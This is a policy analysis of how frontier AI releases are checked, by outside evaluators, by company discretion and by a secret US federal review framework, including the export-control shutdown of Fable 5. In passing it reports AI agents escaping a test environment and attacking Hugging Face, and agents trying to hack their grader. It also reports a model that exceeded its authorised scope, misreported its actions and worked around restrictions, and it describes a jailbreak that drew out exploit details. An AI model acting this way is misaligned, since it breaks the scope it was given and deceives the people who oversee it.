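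Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

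Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, and the social ties are a fair concern in a field this small, but his conclusion goes too far. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is evidence that it can be candid despite the ties. A company also has some reason to make better arguments if it knows someone will describe its weak ones in public. METR can therefore limit what Anthropic credibly claims, though this is much weaker than the power to restrict its actions.

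### What remains when the company chooses

An invited evaluator can keep control of its methods and conclusions, but the company decides who comes, what they look at and how long they stay. Some of this control is hard to object to, because letting outsiders in creates security risks. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

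The larger problem is that evaluators need the companies more than the companies need any one evaluator. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial part by refusing payment. It has also tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, as CAISI did. But it can't study an unreleased Claude or GPT model unless Anthropic or OpenAI lets it, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Such leniency would be hard to detect from outside, because the evaluator might only soften its wording or leave a question out.

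The evaluators don't claim to have solved this problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Transluce, which took the OpenAI assignment and published the assignment's shortcomings, says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency, accountability and oversight.

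## How have companies used their freedom to decide?

Neither government testers nor invited evaluators can stop a release, so their findings affect it only if the company acts on them. Supporters of this arrangement trust the company's judgement and its fear of disaster. Critics think a company can judge a risk correctly and still impose it on other people. Both sides can point to examples from the past three years.

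### The case for company discretion

The people who trained a model know it best. They have seen how its earlier versions failed, and they can run any test without asking for access. OpenAI's staff found the problems that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market in autumn 2026. To find the same problems, an outside agency would have needed access to both that model and its predecessor, and enough time to compare them.

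Companies can also restrict or withdraw a closed model within hours of learning about a problem, while an agency would usually have to gather evidence and hear the company's side before ordering the same thing. Companies can revise their rules as models change, whereas amending a statute can take years. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

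A company also has a lot to lose from a bad release. Customers and staff can leave, and people injured by the company's carelessness can sue for damages under tort law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can even reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his main example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice.

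In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this idea but worries that some applicants may praise a practice just to get the job, which would lead other companies to overestimate its appeal. The spread of embedded assessors fits Amodei's theory, since OpenAI promised them within days of Anthropic doing so. But they burden a company much less than a long delay would.

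### Who gains and who bears the harm

Critics of company discretion can accept all of this and still object that other people bear most of the harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a release would earn a company $200 million and bring society $400 million in total benefit, including the company's earnings. It also has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, of which the company would bear a tenth through lawsuits and lost business. The expected harm is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, and the company's share of that is $50 million. The company releases the model because it expects to gain $150 million, even though the release has an expected net loss of $100 million for society as a whole.

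In this example, the company would gain from the release at any risk below 4%, while society would lose at any risk above 0.8%. Between those levels, the company would choose to release the model even if it judged the danger correctly. To change its decision at a risk of 1%, the law would have to make it bear more than 40% of the harm, or over $20 billion if the worst happened. A company without that much money would go bankrupt and leave the victims uncompensated for the rest. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep tort liability but think it can't ensure safety by itself.

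A company can also be too cautious. Suppose another model would earn the company only $20 million, perhaps because most of its users are researchers who pay little, but would be worth $400 million to society. The chance of harm is 0.5%, and the company would again bear a tenth of any harm.

| Illustrative figures | Company earns half the benefit | Company earns a twentieth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
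| Company's earnings | $200m | $20m |
| Society's total benefit | $400m | $400m |
| Chance of $50bn in harm | 1% | 0.5% |
| Society's expected harm | $500m | $250m |
| Company's tenth of that harm | $50m | $25m |
| Company's expected result | Gains $150m | Loses $5m |
| Society's expected result | Loses $100m | Gains $150m |
| Company's decision | Releases | Holds back |

A company's interests reliably match society's only when its share of the benefit from a release equals its share of the harm. A public authority with a veto could stop a harmful release, but getting a withheld but useful model released would take a subsidy or some protection from lawsuits.

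In practice nobody knows the probabilities this well, and much of the disagreement is about them. If the chance of disaster in the $200 million case were 0.1% instead of 1%, society would expect to gain $350 million from the release, and a regulator would make an expensive mistake by blocking it.

### Why rivals make delay expensive

Competition gives a company another reason to hurry. Suppose two more months of work on the $200 million model would halve the risk. This would save society $250 million in expected harm but the company only $25 million. If the company would lose $60 million in sales to a rival in the meantime, it has no financial reason to wait. Society would lose much less than $60 million from the delay, because most of those customers would use the rival's model.

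Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It proposes shared limits that a developer could exceed only after showing that its safeguards are adequate, but it hasn't settled where the limits should be.

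Companies may not be able to coordinate on their own. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rivals, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement could be difficult. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support.

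A careful company may also have an unselfish reason to keep up with its rivals. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), supposed that rapid development had an 80% chance of going well in one company's hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's. If so, that company would make the world less safe by stopping alone. This reasoning holds if the company is right about itself, but the leaders of every company can believe that theirs is the careful one, in which case none of them would stop.

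In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set the pace, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei was sincere. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he expects "many huge problems" if governments can block releases, but he prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public's interest.

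### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to put Mythos on general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When it announced the preview, the company said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools, and it offered up to $100 million in free use.

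Anthropic went without general sales of its best model for two months, until it launched Fable 5 in June, though no law required it to. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points". Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances can force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. A company short of computing power, for example, gives up less by restricting a model than it appears to.

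OpenAI slowed its AI training after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

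OpenAI then held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported its actions properly. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, which helps it finish long tasks but can also lead it to work around a restriction instead of stopping.

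This was a sacrifice, since OpenAI had a more capable product almost ready to sell. But it had already launched three other models that month, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it's unclear when OpenAI would have announced it otherwise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

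### Anthropic's pauses in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

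Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams. If these transfers last, they may matter more than the delay.

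Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates a far smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company still makes much of the progress it would have made otherwise. The two claims are compatible, because a company can lose much of its lead over a rival in six weeks without much change in when dangerous AI arrives.

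The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would then delay AI that can fully automate that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a single group's model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

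Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay slowed Anthropic. One LessWrong commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were only pretending to delay, an employee would probably expose it. METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to check the company's earlier schedule.

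The company's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend and may also have moved the price.

### How well companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House drew up in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and applied it to what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

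A zero here could mean that a company did nothing to protect its weights or that it protected them without saying so, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about security. The public can't tell which, so such a promise is hard to rely on.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more specific promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that defined intolerable risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that followed against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

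The study applied a demanding standard, and it graded documents, so a company with a vague framework may still behave carefully. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already in the twelve frameworks. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be blamed on immature science.

Some companies also released models without the safety reports people expected. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report on it the following month. A late report can still inform customers, but outsiders can't use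 it to question the release beforehand.

Companies have loosened their frameworks too. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In February 2026, as TIME magazine reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors continued, which may be true, but competitors were already developing more capable models when it made the pledge.

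### Accidents with AI agents

According to LawAI, a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents by late August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worries that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

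Some disclosures came late. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June. In July an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

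A delay in reporting an incident can mean that the company failed to notice it or noticed and kept quiet. A legal deadline for reporting would help when companies keep quiet, but not when their monitoring is poor. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more insight into how companies use models internally. His proposal would help with both problems, because an investigator could find out when the company first had the evidence.

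### Predicting the next decision

Companies' decisions in 2026 show that they sometimes hold back models they could sell, but these decisions are less useful for predicting what a company would do under more pressure. The known delays lasted weeks or a few months, and none is a clear case of a company giving up its market position to a rival for the sake of safety.

The public is also more likely to hear about models that companies hold back than about warnings they overrule. If OpenAI shelved one model after a bad test result, it would matter a great deal whether it had released one or ten others with similar results. Companies could make this clear by publishing, after some months, a list of the models they had considered releasing, with the test results and any objections from their safety staff.

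Written policies have also been a poor guide to what companies do. In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge about training, and in November it delayed a training run without citing any rule that required the delay. Its leaders made both decisions at their own discretion, and they or their successors could decide differently next year.

Most evidence of restraint comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, but every developer has the same freedom. If a government leaves release decisions to companies because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it also leaves them to a company that publishes its safety report a month after launch.

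## What does the US federal review framework ask of companies?

Since August 2026 the United States has had a voluntary federal framework for reviewing, before release, AI models that are unusually good at hacking. President Trump called for the framework in Executive Order 14409, which is public, but his administration has kept the framework itself secret. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the order, leaks and a lawsuit.

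### From a reporting duty to a voluntary review

An earlier federal scheme, which President Biden ordered in October 2023, was compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving the president powers over industry for national defence, to make AI companies report on their largest models. The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold later used in California's SB 1047. Companies had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, how they protected the weights and how their models had done in safety tests. They didn't have to hand over a model or wait for a response before releasing it.

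Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Federal testing then depended on voluntary agreements with the institute that became CAISI. The administration took a new interest in the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 how well Mythos could hack. By 21 May it had an order ready and technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing, but it pulled the order at the last minute, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier plan, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

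### What section 3 provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the review process in one short section, Section 3. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the process. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

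Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but it is unclear whether this means only setting the threshold or also deciding whether each model has reached it. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn how its model scored.

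Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a company can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to get closer help with security but also to face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

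In the order, the 30 days come before companies "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than public release. Many news reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks and software firms on 1 September and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government could have the model from 2 August, before the banks do. If the 30 days ran back from public release, officials would first see it on 2 October, a month after the banks. The 30 days are also a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a company could offer two days.

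The last part of section 3(b) lets companies and the government choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get better tools. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of government records that gives some idea of how the choice works. Companies submitted confidential customer lists to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, and officials replied saying which partners they had cleared. The first of these messages dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was ready.

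Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one through this order because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

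Companies may therefore doubt that they can safely refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The order itself sets no penalty for refusing, so this is a claim about how the government might react to a refusal.

### What the order leaves out

The threshold in section 3(a) identifies the models worth examining, but the order sets no standard for whether they are safe to release. A company could learn that its model is covered but not how strong its safeguards need to be. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as scaffolding for a future mandatory regime. It would be useful for that, but a regulator would still need a safety standard, because a very capable model with good safeguards may be safer than a weaker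 model with none.

The order also covers only hacking. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also very good at hacking. Frontier models tend to improve at many things together, so the threshold may still catch most models that are dangerous in other ways. But section 3 does not direct the agencies to test for those other dangers once they have the model. CAISI's separate agreements can fill some of this gap for companies that have signed them.

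The framework sets no deadline for telling a company whether its model is covered or what the testers found. The company can legally release the model on the planned date, but if it worries about the government's reaction, it may wait without knowing how long the delay will last.

The order provides no appeal process. Section 5 contains a clause, standard in executive orders, under which the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model, or a bank that failed to become a trusted partner, can ask for reconsideration but cannot use the order to require it.

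The secret framework may deal with some of these omissions. At seven pages, though, it has little room for detailed procedures.

### Who takes part

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went over the framework with staff from those three companies, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others.

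Reports differ on what came of the meeting. Fortune (2026) wrote that the companies agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, lists the six named companies among the participants. Its list is probably right, but the government hasn't published one, and outsiders can't tell what taking part commits a company to.

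Elon Musk's xAI is not among the six. It signed the September accord with Trump, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but signing it doesn't show that xAI gives the government early access to its models.

The framework may not cover developers of open-weight models. Three people familiar with it told POLITICO that it exempts such models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The order contains no such exemption, because it defines a covered model only by its hacking ability. Exempting open models matters little as long as they are too weak to reach the threshold. Once one reaches it, early review would matter more than for a closed model, because nobody could withdraw the open model after release. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration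 was considering extending the framework to open models.

### The dispute over secrecy

The White House planned from the start to show the framework only to participating companies, according to three people quoted in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Daily Signal reported that this was for national security reasons and because the document was still changing.

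Security is a good reason to hide the benchmark. A company that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American agencies fear most. But this doesn't explain why the procedure must also be secret. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told the Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The second reason is weaker still, since agencies often publish drafts they expect to revise.

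In August the administration treated the benchmark and threshold as classified but described the framework itself as unclassified (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It has since taken a more restrictive position in court. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, seeking the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The first response was 132 pages long, with nearly all of them redacted. Marcus found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

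Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement struck in September. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny, they were:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
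- a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework
- 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, sent between 25 June and 17 September.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists, and legal protection for advice to the president and discussions within government.

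The case for protecting the customer lists is fairly strong, because attackers could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets. The case for withholding the entire framework seems weaker, because the order already describes its outline. The national security exemption also covers only classified information, so it doesn't apply unless officials classified at least part of the framework after calling it unclassified. By early November no court was known to have ruled on these claims, and the framework was still unpublished.

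The government has also become less open about its other tests. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

In September more than two dozen organisations wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government and could entrench the largest companies, because smaller competitors don't know the rules. They also wanted Congress to have a role.

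Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries about favouritism. In his hypothetical example, an administration secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. As long as the list of partners and the criteria for choosing them stay secret, the public couldn't find out if this happened.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Leaks have partly resolved the first two questions. The third matters most to Britain, because AISI depends on American companies for access to unreleased models. Axios couldn't establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

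### Proposals to change the framework

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. If the threshold is badly chosen or the testers make a mistake, no outsider has enough access to notice. The federation wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

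This would allow a second opinion without making the benchmark public, which answers the strongest argument for secrecy. But these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital could then tell whether it qualified, and a company could see why the government had turned down one of its customers.

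The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a law. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Under its proposal, the president could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the restriction and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. Companies would be able to appeal, which the order doesn't allow for, but in return they would have to accept a power to restrict models that the order disclaims.

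Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the two groups that led the coalition's letter, proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would cover internal use, which the order largely misses. The order counts the government's 30 days back from a planned release, so a company that keeps a model for its own researchers may never be invited to share it.

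## What happened when the US government stopped a release without a set process?

The US government first forced a frontier model off the market in June 2026, before its voluntary review framework was ready. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. A person close to the company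 told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but that claim comes only from Anthropic's side.

Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already strained over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and therefore before anyone reported the jailbreak.

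Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak. They prompted Fable 5 into identifying software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

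The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that the government set a 90-minute deadline and had never before raised a national security threat. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that officials, by contrast, described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei had argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. Both accounts could be true if the calls began well before the formal deadline.

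At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to a Fable or Mythos model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the order covered many of Anthropic's users in the United States and some of its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

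### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington that weekend and met officials almost every day. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, the government wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts consider that impossible with current methods. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, as officials could vet a short list of users but not the public.

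Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic had also made promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, lists the three in Lutnick's letter: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power to help test them.

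The promises may have done more than the classifier to end the dispute. When Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, all of them produced the same exploit demonstration, so blocking it in Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to stay off until Anthropic replaced them.

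### OpenAI's approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol for about 20 customers the administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI had shown the model to officials before launch, who asked for a limited start. Sam Altman wrote that the company had been planning an "open access launch".

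OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts the model below "Critical", the company's most dangerous class, for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch as the best route to a wider release within weeks. It objected to making such a process the "long-term default", because that would keep the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer networks.

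CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. According to Quartz (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. He also named Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as participants. This was less disruptive than what happened to Anthropic because no customer had built anything on GPT-5.6 Sol before the restrictions began.

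In July CNBC reported similar arrangements for other models. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these early users themselves. One source said future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner. Another said the White House would decide through Gold Eagle, a programme it had just launched with companies to find and fix software flaws.

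A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But the messages about cleared partners, which the government later withheld from Protect Democracy, support what CNBC's sources said about who was choosing. The messages don't show what would have happened to a company that ignored the government's answer.

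### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds he cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

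Both grounds are hard to apply to a chatbot. The export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick didn't identify any item that required Fable 5. Mayer Brown, a law firm, adds that earlier export policy had dealt with a model's weights or source code, which a foreign buyer could take away and run. Fable 5's customers didn't receive its weights or source code.

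If a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, a server in the United States runs the model and only the answer travels to Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power. The opinions are better evidence of that, since Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

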